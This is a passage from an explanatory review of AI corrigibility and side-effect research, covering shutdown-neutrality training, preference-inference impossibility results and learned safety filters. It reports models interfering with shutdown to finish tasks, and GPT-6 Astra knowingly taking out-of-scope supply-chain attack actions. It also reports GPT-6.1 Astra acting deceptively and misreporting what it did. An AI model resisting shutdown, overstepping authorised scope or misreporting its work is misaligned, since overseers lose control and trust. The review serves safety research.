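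Gillen concedes that catching each fault improves the odds of success, but he expects the improvement to level off early. His estimate that this approach is almost certain to fail rests on thought experiments about how future systems might work. Yudkowsky and Soares rely partly on years of failed attempts to formalise the shutdown button, though they say researchers have not exhausted the possibilities. Christiano's argument is also informal, and none of the four measures whether errors shrink or grow from one generation of systems to the next.

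### Nayebi's ordered objectives

In a mixed design, developers fix the order of priorities by hand and the system learns how to judge each one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes five objectives and suggests how developers could estimate each one in a language model.

| Objective, in order of priority | Score in one round | Possible estimate in a language model |
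|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval; −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | The probability it gives to stopping |
| Access to the off switch | Minus any change in the predicted chance that the switch works | A measure of its influence on the switch |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true; −1 otherwise | Accuracy against retrieved sources |
| Low impact | Minus the average change in a set of auxiliary scores | The distance between its internal representations |
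| The task | Between −B and B | An ordinary reward learned from ratings |

The fourth objective adapts Turner and colleagues' attainable utility preservation to a system that can't see everything. The total is a weighted sum:

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, with α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅ > 0

The gaps between the weights have to be wide enough that a gain on the task can't pay for a violation. Three margins measure this, where c is the size of the smallest possible impact penalty above zero:

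Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ (acting without approval)

Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ (lying)

Δ₃ = cα₄ − 2Bα₅ (avoidable impact)

If all three margins are positive and the system knows the true scores, Nayebi proves that the best policy in a single round is to wait for approval, leave the switch alone, tell the truth and keep its impact to the minimum. If it has to learn the scores, the probability of a violation has an upper bound:

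P(violation) ≤ (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) · (ε_plan + 4ε_model)

Here ε_plan is how far the system's policy falls short of the best one, and ε_model is the error in its learned total score.

Suppose B and c are both 1 and the weights are 12, 7, 6, 4 and 1. The margins are then 6, 6 and 2. With both errors at 0.01, the probability of a violation is at most 4.2%. If c falls to 0.6, the third margin shrinks to 0.4 and the bound rises to 14%.

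The abstract describes ε_model as a mean-squared error, but the theorem requires the largest error in any possible history, which is much more demanding. Suppose the system's truthfulness score is perfect except in one very rare kind of conversation, where it is off by 1 point. With a weight of 6, the worst-case error is 6, which puts the bound far above 1, so it guarantees nothing. Developers can measure average error on test data, but they can't rule out a large error in a situation they never tested.

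The bound for several rounds is weaker. With T rounds and a discount of γ per round, it is:

P(violation) ≤ C · (ε_plan + 4ε_model / (1 − γ)) · (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1))

C is again the sum of the inverse margins, but with an allowance for later rewards first subtracted from each margin. The last factor grows quickly with the number of rounds because a late violation reduces the system's discounted total only slightly, so a nearly optimal system can still commit one. When γ is 0.05, the factor is 21 for two rounds and about 168,000 for five.

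A discount factor of 0.05 gives very little weight to later rewards, but the proof only works with a small one. The allowance for later rewards is more than 8α₄ · γ/(1 − γ), because each of the first three weights is larger than α₄. The third margin is at most α₄ before this allowance is subtracted, so it stays positive only if γ is below 1/9. Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards when γ is larger, but doesn't work out how that would affect the margins.

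Nayebi also offers a guarantee that the system benefits people on balance. In one round, the guarantee holds if the errors are small and a person turns the system off whenever acting would be worse than stopping. Over several rounds, it requires every safe round to be worth at least B on average. Since B is also the most that any round can be worth, every safe round must be worth exactly B, and the formula then allows no error.

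The objection that Soares and colleagues raised against penalties also applies here. Among the truthful, low-impact messages, the assistant picks the one that leads the person to the response that scores best on the task. If the task score is wrong, the assistant could choose true statements that win approval for a bad plan. It also has to wait for approval before every action, and Nayebi shows that it can be perfectly corrigible and still do harm if the person approves everything.

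Nayebi ran no experiments, but the design usefully separates what people can inspect from what the system must learn. Anyone can read the order of priorities and check the weights. The system still has to learn five narrower judgements, and two of them, truth and impact, are themselves difficult.

### Training for neutrality about shutdown

Another approach is to train a system to have no preference about how long it runs. Carissa Cullen and colleagues do this in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), building on work by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. They want agents that prefer one course of events to another only if both last equally long.

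Thornley's condition differs from utility indifference, which makes two outcomes exactly equal in value. If a robot is indifferent between a short run with one coin and a long run with ten, adding a coin to the long run makes it prefer the long run. Under Thornley's condition, the robot has no preference between the two runs, with or without the extra coin. But it still prefers ten coins to nine when the runs are equally long, so it has a reason to do its job well.

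Cullen and colleagues train for this with a reward scheme called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Histories. The agent plays the same small world several times and earns less each time it repeats a run length. It also earns more the closer its result comes to the best possible for a run of that length.

In a simplified version, suppose a perfect run earns 1 point, and each earlier run of the same length cuts this by a further 10%. An agent that always chooses the long run earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 3.44 points over four runs. One that chooses long or short with equal odds averages 3.71. The scheme rewards the agent for choosing lengths at random and then doing as well as it can in each run.

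Cullen and colleagues score the agents on neutrality, which is highest when every available run length is equally likely, and on usefulness, which is performance relative to run length. In gridworlds, the trained agents scored close to the maximum on both. Unlike Nayebi's theorems, these results are evidence that ordinary training can produce the disposition. A tester can check neutrality by counting how often each run length occurs.

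However, neutrality is much narrower than corrigibility. It removes one reason to resist shutdown, but an agent that chooses at random how long to run will still delay shutdown about half the time if delaying has no downside for it. Neutrality also gives the agent no reason to be honest or to accept a change to its goals. The results come from small worlds in which the possible run lengths are known, but a capable system working for Alice could affect how long it runs in ways nobody had listed.

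### Teaching the notion through written principles

AI developers mostly teach corrigibility in ordinary language. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, the models should give human oversight priority over their other values during the current period of AI development. A model may object openly or decline to help, but it should not use deception or sabotage to resist shutdown or retraining. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by who gave them. Since 2025, it has also required models that work independently to stay within an agreed scope, which covers acceptable side effects and when to check back with the user.

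Like written definitions, these documents have the advantage that anyone can read them. But developers train the models on examples and ratings, and what a model learns may differ from the text. Nayebi criticises such training for merging every norm into a single learned score. The document may rank oversight above the task, but nothing guarantees that the learned score will do the same when the two conflict.

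### Shutdown tests and scope

Shutdown tests deliberately make finishing a task conflict with allowing a shutdown. In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, gave language models simple problems and warned them partway through that the computer would soon shut down. Several leading models sometimes interfered with the shutdown so that they could finish, even when instructed not to. The highest rate of interference was 97% of runs, but rates varied greatly with the model and the wording of the prompt.

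Other researchers found that the resistance fell to zero when the prompt said that allowing shutdown was more important than finishing the task. A model also complied when the researchers said they would delete and replace it afterwards and asked it to let this happen. These results suggest that the models were pursuing the task too hard, not protecting themselves, but Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't require a desire to survive. It is somewhat reassuring that a clearer instruction solved the problem, though people can't write one for a conflict they haven't foreseen.

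More recent evidence concerns whether models stay within the limits of a task. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute ran simulated tests of an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, and counted how often models carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain.

| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
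| GPT-5.5 (fewer tests) | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

In some runs, Astra went ahead even though the instructions said that anything not listed was out of scope. It sometimes reasoned that an action was outside the permitted scope and took it anyway, for example because it believed the action was harmless. So the model understood the limit in at least some of these failures. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off during the tests, and the institute noted that Astra may have behaved differently if it recognised the simulation, so the figures don't show how often the released product would do this.

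On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra planned for October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model went beyond what it was authorised to do without checking back and behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. In some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it also used external tools when doing so was unsafe. Both accounts draw on a Wall Street Journal report and give no failure rates, so people outside OpenAI can't compare the two models quantitatively.

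GPT-6.1 Astra did improve on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the tendency to give up before finishing a difficult task. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it is difficult to keep a model within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. This resembles the conflict that Yudkowsky and Soares predicted, although one model's results can't show that it is unavoidable. OpenAI caught the problem before release, so its developers can make the kind of repair that Christiano's argument depends on. They plan to investigate what made the model worse than its predecessor, and Gillen's question is whether they will find the cause or only train away the behaviour that the tests revealed.

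## The case that a narrow notion still requires human values

Researchers who try to teach a system about side effects, constraints or corrigibility hope that each of these concepts is much simpler than everything people value. Sceptics reply that whether a change is harmful depends on what people want. To recognise harmful changes in general, a system might therefore first have to learn most of what people want.

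Armstrong illustrates this with a supposedly low-impact system that has four possible outputs. Three of them each turn on a green, red or blue light. The fourth either turns on a yellow light or starts a nuclear war, and its designers can't remember which. The war is obviously the larger impact, but someone who gained 100 points from an hour without yellow lights and lost an astronomical number if one came on would consider the war the low-impact choice. Nobody has such preferences, but a formula can treat the yellow light as harmless only if someone has ruled those preferences out, which takes some knowledge of human values. Turner rejects this framing because his penalty measures changes in what a system could attain, not in how well one set of preferences is satisfied.

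### Low impact and bad impact

In Arbital's *Low impact*, Yudkowsky hopes that "have fewer side effects" has a simple core, which a system could learn from a manageable amount of training even if nobody can write it down. He doesn't expect "avoid bad side effects" to have one, because "bad" depends on values that are complicated and easy to get slightly wrong. A list of bad effects would also omit harms that nobody had thought of, and a system that gained new abilities could cause them.

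By this standard, most of the learned notions described so far are difficult. RLSP gives vases and batteries different weights because Alice wants one kind of change but not the other.

Even a narrow notion of impact may depend on human values, however. Suppose people tell a system to paint every car pink with as few other effects as possible. The system shouldn't try to stop people from noticing that their cars are pink, but if the paint contains self-replicating machines, it should try to stop them from spreading afterwards. Both effects follow from completing the task, and the obvious difference is that people are fine with the first and not the second. A system that relies on this difference would again have to judge which impacts are bad.

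Yudkowsky considers counting only unusual consequences as side effects, a distinction that doesn't mention values. Almost every way of painting cars pink leads people to notice, so that wouldn't count as a side effect, but very few ways lead to spreading machines, so that would. However, if the task is to shut down a nuclear power plant, people want the system to lean towards preventing any release of radioactivity, not to aim for the typical result.

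He also suggests a fallback that leaves the value judgements to people. The system would sort the consequences of its plan by size and ask its operators about the largest. Shah and colleagues similarly suggest that a robot using RLSP could tell Alice where her apparent preferences conflict with her instructions and ask her what to do. Either way, people have to judge each plan, which is part of the work a learned notion was meant to save them.

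### Behaviour comes from a planner and a reward

If a system must learn some human values, can it get them by watching people? Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone is not enough. They treat what a person does as the product of two hidden things:

π = p(R)

R is the person's reward function. The planner p is the way the person turns R into actions, including every bias and mistake, and the policy π is the resulting behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π completely, so it can predict what the person would do in any situation and would learn nothing more by watching. The observer still has to work out which part of π comes from p and which from R.

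Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces that policy whatever reward it receives. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function, just as knowing that two numbers add up to 12 rules out no value for the first.

More varied observations can resolve some other kinds of ambiguity. If Alice's walk gives no information about carpets, the robot can watch her in a room where only one path crosses a carpet. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that behaviour in sufficiently different environments can yield a reward that works in new ones, even if the observer can't fully identify the true reward. But if Alice's planner is unknown, extra rooms don't help, because a planner that ignores rewards can match her behaviour in every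 room.

Using an earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann also show that whatever the observer does, some reward function consistent with the behaviour makes the observer's loss at least half the worst possible loss. This applies even to a robot that stands still. Written penalties have the same problem, because designers who choose inaction as the baseline assume that people can live with the results of inaction.

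### Why the simplest explanation is not the right one

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't help here, because three absurd explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest-scoring action | 1 for whatever Alice does, 0 for anything else |
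| Anti-rational: picks the lowest-scoring action | −1 for whatever Alice does, 0 for anything else |
| Indifferent: does what Alice does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. The argument then has four steps:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward that fit Alice's behaviour can run them to reproduce it. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
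2. A few extra lines of code turn a description of the behaviour into any of the three absurd pairs, so all three are close to the minimum.
3. A sensible pair needs more information, because it has to specify which of Alice's actions were mistakes and how bad they were. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair would have to give the size of this effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.
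4. Reversing both parts of a sensible pair takes only two minus signs. Even if simplicity favoured sensible pairs, it would not separate Alice's preferences from their exact opposite.

Suppose, for illustration, that the absurd pairs each take 1,010 bits to describe and the sensible pair takes 1,100. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability for each extra bit, so the sensible pair is about 10²⁷ times less likely than each absurd one. Further observation can't change these odds, because all the pairs predict the same behaviour.

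The third step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. They support it with evidence that people disagree about what is rational, both across and within cultures, and that one person's answer can change. The other steps assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could design one in which the sensible pair is the shortest program.

They also examine some possible repairs. Counting a program's running time as well as its length makes no difference. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the three absurd pairs, but still allows mixtures that use one of these pairs in some situations and another in the rest.

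### The vase and the wrong Alice

Consider again the room where the direct route takes 4 steps and breaks the vase, and the detour takes 6 steps and doesn't. Alice loses 1 point per step and 5 for breaking the vase. Three explanations fit the intact vase equally well:

| Explanation | Value of direct route | Value of detour | How she chooses | Chance that the vase is intact | What the robot does with the inferred vase weight |
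|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants the vase intact | −9 | −6 | Usually picks the better route | 0.95 | Walks around it |
| She wants the opposite of all this | +9 | +6 | Usually picks the worse route | 0.95 | Breaks it |
| She wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Takes the detour 95% of the time out of habit | 0.95 | Breaks it |

The second Alice wants the vase broken but nearly always fails to break it. She also likes long walks but keeps choosing the shorter one when no vase is involved. In a less extreme version, Alice is competent at everything else but always misjudges where the vase is. Anyone who knows her would dismiss both stories, because an adult who wants to break a vase can do so. That is a belief about her planner, which the robot can't infer from her behaviour alone.

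Armstrong and Mindermann give a more natural example, also with an Alice. She is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only one unlikely hand could beat. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare cards. She may want the money and believe, from the odds, that her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, from his confidence, that his hand is better. These goals are opposites, but either one, with its matching belief, would make the call rational. An observer might be able to tell which goal she has by examining the procedure in her head, but only if they knew what each part of it stood for.

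### What RLSP assumes about Alice

RLSP avoids the absurd explanations because Shah and colleagues rule them out in advance. Their reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, so it can't give a point for "whatever Alice does". Their Alice is Boltzmann-rational with a positive β, so she can neither ignore her reward nor pursue its opposite. In the two-route room, only the product of β and the reward matters, so reversing the signs of β and every weight leaves the probability of each choice unchanged. The robot therefore couldn't tell which signs are right, however many intact vases it saw.

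Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like these normative because they concern what counts as a reasonable preference or a mistake. A critic can fairly say that RLSP learns how much Alice cares about vases only after its designers have assumed a simple model of human rationality.

That theory is also wrong in its details. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) describe all the common models of behaviour as misspecified, and work out how far real behaviour can differ from a model before the inferred reward becomes unacceptably wrong.

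How much the error matters depends on its type. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that a model of perfect choice tolerates no error, whereas the Boltzmann model can tolerate many kinds and still lead to a reward under which the right behaviour is best. Impatience is harder to deal with. Many people would choose $110 on day 31 over $100 on day 30, but take the $100 when day 30 arrives. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the behaviour of people who discount the future like this generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the best policy.

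In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) used simulated people to test whether a system could learn people's biases instead. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A system that attributes this to short-sightedness might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so the student can write it again.

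They got around the impossibility result in two ways. In one, the system first saw tasks where it knew the person's reward, so it could learn how the person planned. In the other, it assumed that the person was close to optimal. Learning the planner sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network planned so imprecisely that the loss in accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning. They concluded that systems will need some built-in knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future.

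A bias that designers understand can even help them infer what a person wants. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole no matter what they want, so an observer learns nothing about their preferences from the move. An over-optimistic person risks the hole to head for the larger reward, so the observer learns which reward is larger.

None of this rules out workable assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result is "no reason for despair", and hope that a few minimal assumptions will let a system infer the rest from data. People regularly judge what others want and what mistakes they have made, and these judgments often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Shah makes a similar point about Armstrong's objections in general, arguing that researchers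 in other fields, such as programming languages, often get decent results on problems that a theorem of this kind shows can't be solved in full generality.

### Whether a narrow notion needs weaker assumptions

The best argument for the middle route is that a robot can be wrong about much of Alice's planner and still protect the vase. Suppose it has watched her walk to the door many times, and she took the detour 95% of the time. It knows she loses 1 point per step, but has to assume a value for β.

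| Assumed β | Inferred cost to Alice of a broken vase | Robot accepts 2 extra steps? | Robot accepts 6 extra steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 4.9 | Yes | No |
| 2 | 3.5 | Yes | No |
| −1 | −0.9 (she gains) | No | No |

For a detour the same length as Alice's, any positive β gives the right answer, so the robot needs to assume only that she tends to choose what she prefers. This is a far weaker assumption than a full model of her reasoning. But to decide whether to take 6 extra steps, the robot needs to know how reliably she chooses what she prefers.

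In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version of this contrast. They consider a person who is still learning what works, and assume only that the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero. In the simplest setting, an observer can do almost as well as the person by treating the person's last choice as the best one. But no method can guarantee recovering the full reward. If the person instead becomes Boltzmann-rational over time, with a known β, the observer can recover the full reward once the reward's zero point is fixed.

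These results favour learned limits over learned penalties. The weaker assumption is enough for a robot that only has to learn that Alice avoids the vase. A method like RLSP needs the stronger assumption because it adds the inferred weights to a new task, so it also has to estimate how much she cares.

Even the weaker assumption fails for harms that people neglect. Suppose Alice often forgets to water her plants, and they die. A robot that assumes she tends to choose what she prefers will conclude that she doesn't mind dead plants. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against this inference, since failing to reach an achievable goal doesn't mean someone wanted to fail. To correct the error, the designers would have to tell the robot that Alice is forgetful about plants but careful with vases. They might manage this for one household. But a system that acts across a whole economy could cause many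 more kinds of harm, and people neglect each kind differently, so its designers would need a much fuller theory of human error.

Armstrong's earlier point, that people largely agree about vases, is a reason to expect the necessary assumptions to be uncontroversial, though not necessarily few.

### Learning shared norms instead

Some researchers would avoid the problem by not inferring individual preferences at all. Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, argues that AI systems should instead follow the shared and changing norms of human societies. According to the abstract of her ICML talk, societies get people to cooperate by classifying behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable, through both informal and formal processes, rather than by giving them the same preferences. People then adjust what they do to fit.

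This changes what the robot has to infer. Learning Alice's preferences requires splitting her behaviour into a planner and a reward, neither of which the robot can see. It can instead learn a norm by predicting whether people would object to a broken vase, and people express such objections openly. A secret wish to see the vase broken would not change the norm. Norms can also exist where preferences give no guidance. For example, a driver may not care which side of the road people use, but still needs to know which side is the convention.

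Shah is optimistic about norms because even children learn not to litter or take other people's things, whereas people struggle to say what their values are. He sees this as evidence that learning norms is easier than learning all human values, though not that it is easier than corrigibility. He also thinks following norms may be enough to avoid catastrophe.

Sceptics answer that norms may be as complicated as the values behind them. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) describe human norms as complex and culturally varied, and argue that a system needs a model of how rule systems work to learn them. People's behaviour also gives only patchy evidence of their norms. In a review of Abram Demski's research agenda *Learning Normativity*, Jérémy notes that people follow norms imperfectly and seldom signal approval when others follow them.

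An exchange in the LessWrong discussion of *Low impact* illustrates the disagreement. One participant argues that designers don't need to list every prohibition, as long as they give the system enough information to predict human judgements. The other doubts that a system can learn the category of everything to avoid, and would worry much less if a simple, trainable concept covered that category and still allowed useful work. A system that predicts human judgements badly might also treat a great many changes as possibly objectionable, and so do very little.

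Norms don't remove the need for a normative assumption either. Designers who build a robot to follow people's verdicts assume that those verdicts are good enough guides to harm, and people can overlook or excuse a harm. But the designers can at least test the robot's predictions against what people say, whereas they couldn't learn from anything Alice does in the two-route room whether they had chosen the right sign for β.

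## Whether the features can be learned without human values

Even with the right sign for β, a robot can only protect what its features measure. In the gridworlds, Shah and colleagues gave RLSP a feature that counted broken vases, so it only had to infer how Alice felt about that number. If designers must choose such features for every place where a robot works, they still have to list the things that matter. The middle route needs far less human input if a system can find suitable features in data that nobody has labelled as good or bad.

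### One state fits too many rewards

Suppose a room contains ten things, each in one of two conditions (the vase is whole or broken, the lamp is on or off, and so on), so the room has 1,024 possible states. Suppose also that RLSP has a feature only for the vase and infers that Alice keeps it intact 95% of the time. If the other nine things are equally likely to be in either condition, the exact state the robot finds, with the vase intact, has a probability of 0.95/512, or about 0.2%.

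If the reward can give every state its own score, one candidate gives 1 point to the state the robot found and 0 to the other 1,023. If Alice controlled all ten things and pursued that reward reliably, she would have produced this state almost every time. This candidate makes the observed state about 500 times more likely than a dislike of broken vases does.

This reward would be a poor guide for a robot. If Alice asks the robot to switch the lamp off permanently, the room will score 0 whatever else happens, so breaking the vase on the way would not lower the robot's reward. Inverse reinforcement learning can also produce degenerate rewards like this, but RLSP has less evidence against them because it uses only the state in which Alice's behaviour ended.

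With one feature for each of the ten things, a weighted sum could still rank the observed state first. But it would penalize each departure from that state separately, so the robot would have a reason not to break the vase even after switching off the lamp. This protection comes from the list of features, which people wrote for the gridworlds.

### Facts or values

Shah is unsure whether features are more like facts, which he expects capable systems to learn anyway, or more like values. Some ways of dividing up the world seem natural, and a powerful system would probably find them, but they may seem natural only because people already think in those terms. Fodor's "fridgeons", defined as particles that exist while his fridge is on, are a precise category that nobody has any use for.

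Reversibility is a good candidate for a purely factual feature. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites work by Grinsztajn and colleagues in which a system learns reversibility from the order of observations. A broken vase never becomes whole again, so if a system can always tell which of two pictures came first, it has evidence that the change between them is irreversible. It can learn this without being told that vases matter. But as with relative reachability, a used battery counts the same as a broken vase, so reversibility alone doesn't show which permanent changes Alice minds.

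A system that has to deal with people might also learn their values as facts about its environment. *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020) claims to have evidence that an agent implicitly learns human preferences if its environment contains humans, even simulated ones, and doesn't learn them otherwise. If that holds more widely, a household robot that predicts Alice's behavior well will already represent what upsets her. Designers would still have to find that information among everything else the robot has learned.

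### How Deep RLSP learns its features

Lindner and colleagues developed Deep RLSP to run RLSP in worlds too large for hand-made features. It learns the features first, from separate data, and uses the observed state only to set their weights. They rejected the obvious alternative, a neural network reward that learns its features from the observed state, because one state contains too little information to determine the features, so the network would probably learn a degenerate reward.

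The features come from a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. The first turns each state into 30 numbers, which serve as the features, and the second is trained to rebuild the state from those numbers. Lindner and colleagues normally trained the pair on recordings of a simulated robot moving at random, so this training used no information about what anyone wants.

RLSP considered every possible past, which is hopeless for a body with continuously moving joints. Deep RLSP samples likely pasts by working backwards from the observed state. One learned model guesses the last action, another guesses the state before that action, and the two alternate. The gradient is then a subtraction:

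∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) ≈ features along the simulated pasts − features along forward runs

The forward runs start where the simulated pasts began and follow the behaviour that suits the current weights. In the room with two routes, this gives the same gradient as RLSP. The forward runs differ from the simulated pasts because only the simulated pasts have to end in the observed state. The weights stop changing when the two match.

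Small errors in the backward models add up with every step, so Lindner and colleagues began with one-step pasts and lengthened them to at most ten steps. Pasts of up to 30 steps gave worse results. Ten steps in these simulators cover only a moment of movement, which is a serious restriction for side effects because evidence of care builds up over a long past.

The method also does not use information about Alice's starting state, which allows a degenerate past in which she began in the present state and did nothing. Lindner and colleagues did not run into this problem, but they warn that this information might be crucial in some applications.

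### What the movement tests found

The main tests used three simulated bodies: a pendulum that has to stay upright, a running "cheetah" and a one-legged "hopper". For each task, an expert algorithm learned from the true reward. Deep RLSP then received snapshots of the expert performing the task and had to infer the reward from them. Lindner and colleagues compared this with copying the features, a method that rewards the robot for resembling the snapshots without simulating any past. Each score below is an average over three training runs, followed by its standard error.

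| Task | Snapshots | Deep RLSP | Copying the features | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance the pendulum | 1 | 303 ± 299 | 6 ± 2 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah runs forward | 1 | 4,591 ± 2,073 | 6,466 ± 3,343 | 13,236 |
| Cheetah runs forward | 50 | 6,078 ± 589 | 4,504 ± 2,970 | 13,236 |
| Cheetah runs backward | 1 | 5,730 ± 2,733 | 12,443 ± 645 | 13,361 |
| Cheetah runs backward | 50 | 7,588 ± 171 | 11,616 ± 178 | 13,361 |
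| Hopper moves forward | 1 | 1,850 ± 634 | 2,537 ± 363 | 3,363 |

The hopper's scores come from a version in which a fall lowers the score but does not end the run. When a fall did end the run, both methods scored below 100.

The pendulum result, which appears to clearly favor simulating the past, is fragile. Its standard error over three runs is almost as large as its average, which means that one run earned nearly all the points and the other two failed. A pendulum that moves at random also falls over so quickly that the models would get no examples of it balanced, so for this task Lindner and colleagues added recordings of an expert balancing it. The features were therefore learned from data that already reflected someone's idea of success.

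On the backward run, copying the features recovered 93% of the expert's score from one snapshot, and Deep RLSP recovered 43%. The snapshots include the speed of each joint, so a single one shows which way the cheetah is running and how fast. Simulating the past made the result worse, but the success of copying is good evidence that the learned features captured what mattered for running, even though they came from random movement.

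The simulated past was more useful for skills that are hard to write down as a reward. From one snapshot of a cheetah balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance and hop slowly forward, though it sometimes fell over. Copying the features produced nothing similar. Deep RLSP needed 50 snapshots to imitate a jumping skill closely. Lindner and colleagues judged these results by watching videos, because no true reward existed and their attempt at a numerical measure was inconclusive.

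### What the tests left out

Deep RLSP succeeded with learned features on the movement tasks, but none of those tasks involved a side effect. Lindner and colleagues also ran it on the side-effect gridworlds, where it avoided side effects as RLSP had, but there they kept the hand-made features. They explain that the doors in the vase room are just locations, indistinguishable from other squares, so nothing would lead an autoencoder to single them out.

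The gridworlds also show that the method's success can depend on a small choice of feature. Copying the features failed in the vase room because the chosen feature counted broken vases. The count was zero, so the copied weight was zero and the robot ignored the vase. Lindner and colleagues think the method would probably have worked if the feature had counted unbroken vases instead.

The movement tasks were also easy for an autoencoder. Each state was a list of positions and speeds with fewer than 30 numbers, and the autoencoder had 30 features to describe it, so it could keep all the information. With camera images, the network has to leave things out. If a vase covers 20 pixels of an image 64 pixels square, it makes up about 0.5% of the image, so a network that reconstructs everything except the vase makes only a very small error. In their article for AIhub, Lindner and Shah call the method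 very promising for learning constraints such as "don't break the vase", but say that their simple way of learning features is unlikely to work in much bigger environments or on real robots.

### Learned features that lose the obstacle

Later robotics research gives a better idea of what learned features leave out, though it uses labels where RLSP uses the state of the world. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a latent safety filter. A network called a world model turns camera images into learned features and predicts how an action will change them. Designers label recordings as safe or unsafe, and a classifier learns to recognise failures from the features. The filter then overrides actions that lead towards a failure. Designers don't have to define a failure such as a spill in terms of pixels, but the classifier can only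 use information that the features contain.

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) tested whether features learned without safety labels contain enough information to tell safe actions from unsafe ones. A simulated robot steers a ball through a maze that contains a randomly placed block. The block is visible in the camera images but absent from the readings of the ball's position and speed. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in where the block is, so that the same push is safe in one scene and causes a collision in the other.

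They compared three ways of using the labels. The first trains only a classifier on top of a finished world model. The second also uses the labels to train the world model. The third trains a separate encoder (the network that produces the features) on the labels alone. They set each filter to accept about 2% of all unsafe actions.

| What the labels train | Scene pairs the filter told apart | Collisions with the block it let through | Safe actions it refused | Reachable goals the robot reached |
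|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier only | 0% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| The world model too | 10% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| A separate encoder | 86% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

The ordinary world model's features left out the block. They were practically identical for the two scenes in a pair, so no classifier built on them could have done much better. The 2% limit did not reveal the problem because most hazards in the maze were walls, which the filter could predict from the ball's position. With the separate encoder, the robot reached as many goals as it did without a filter, but 6% of its runs ended against a wall, compared with 1% or fewer for the other two.

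These results come from one maze and one kind of world model, and Mootz and colleagues trained each of the first two encoders only once. The world model learns by predicting its own features. An autoencoder learns by reconstructing the image, so it might have kept information about the block. Still, this is close to the experiment missing from Deep RLSP, and the features learned without human judgements failed the test. Adding labels to the world model's training barely helped, but an encoder trained only on judgements of what was safe produced useful features.

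The same problem affects methods that let people specify a new limit later. With *AnySafe* (2025), a user gives the filter an example image of what to avoid. A state then counts as a failure if the similarity between its learned features and the example's exceeds a calibrated threshold. If the features don't encode the block, no threshold will distinguish a collision from a near miss.

Sometimes the necessary information never reaches the features. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a real robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate, with instructions to keep it below 72°C. A filter that used both an ordinary and an infrared camera lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials, while a filter with only the ordinary camera failed to lift it in 85% of trials.

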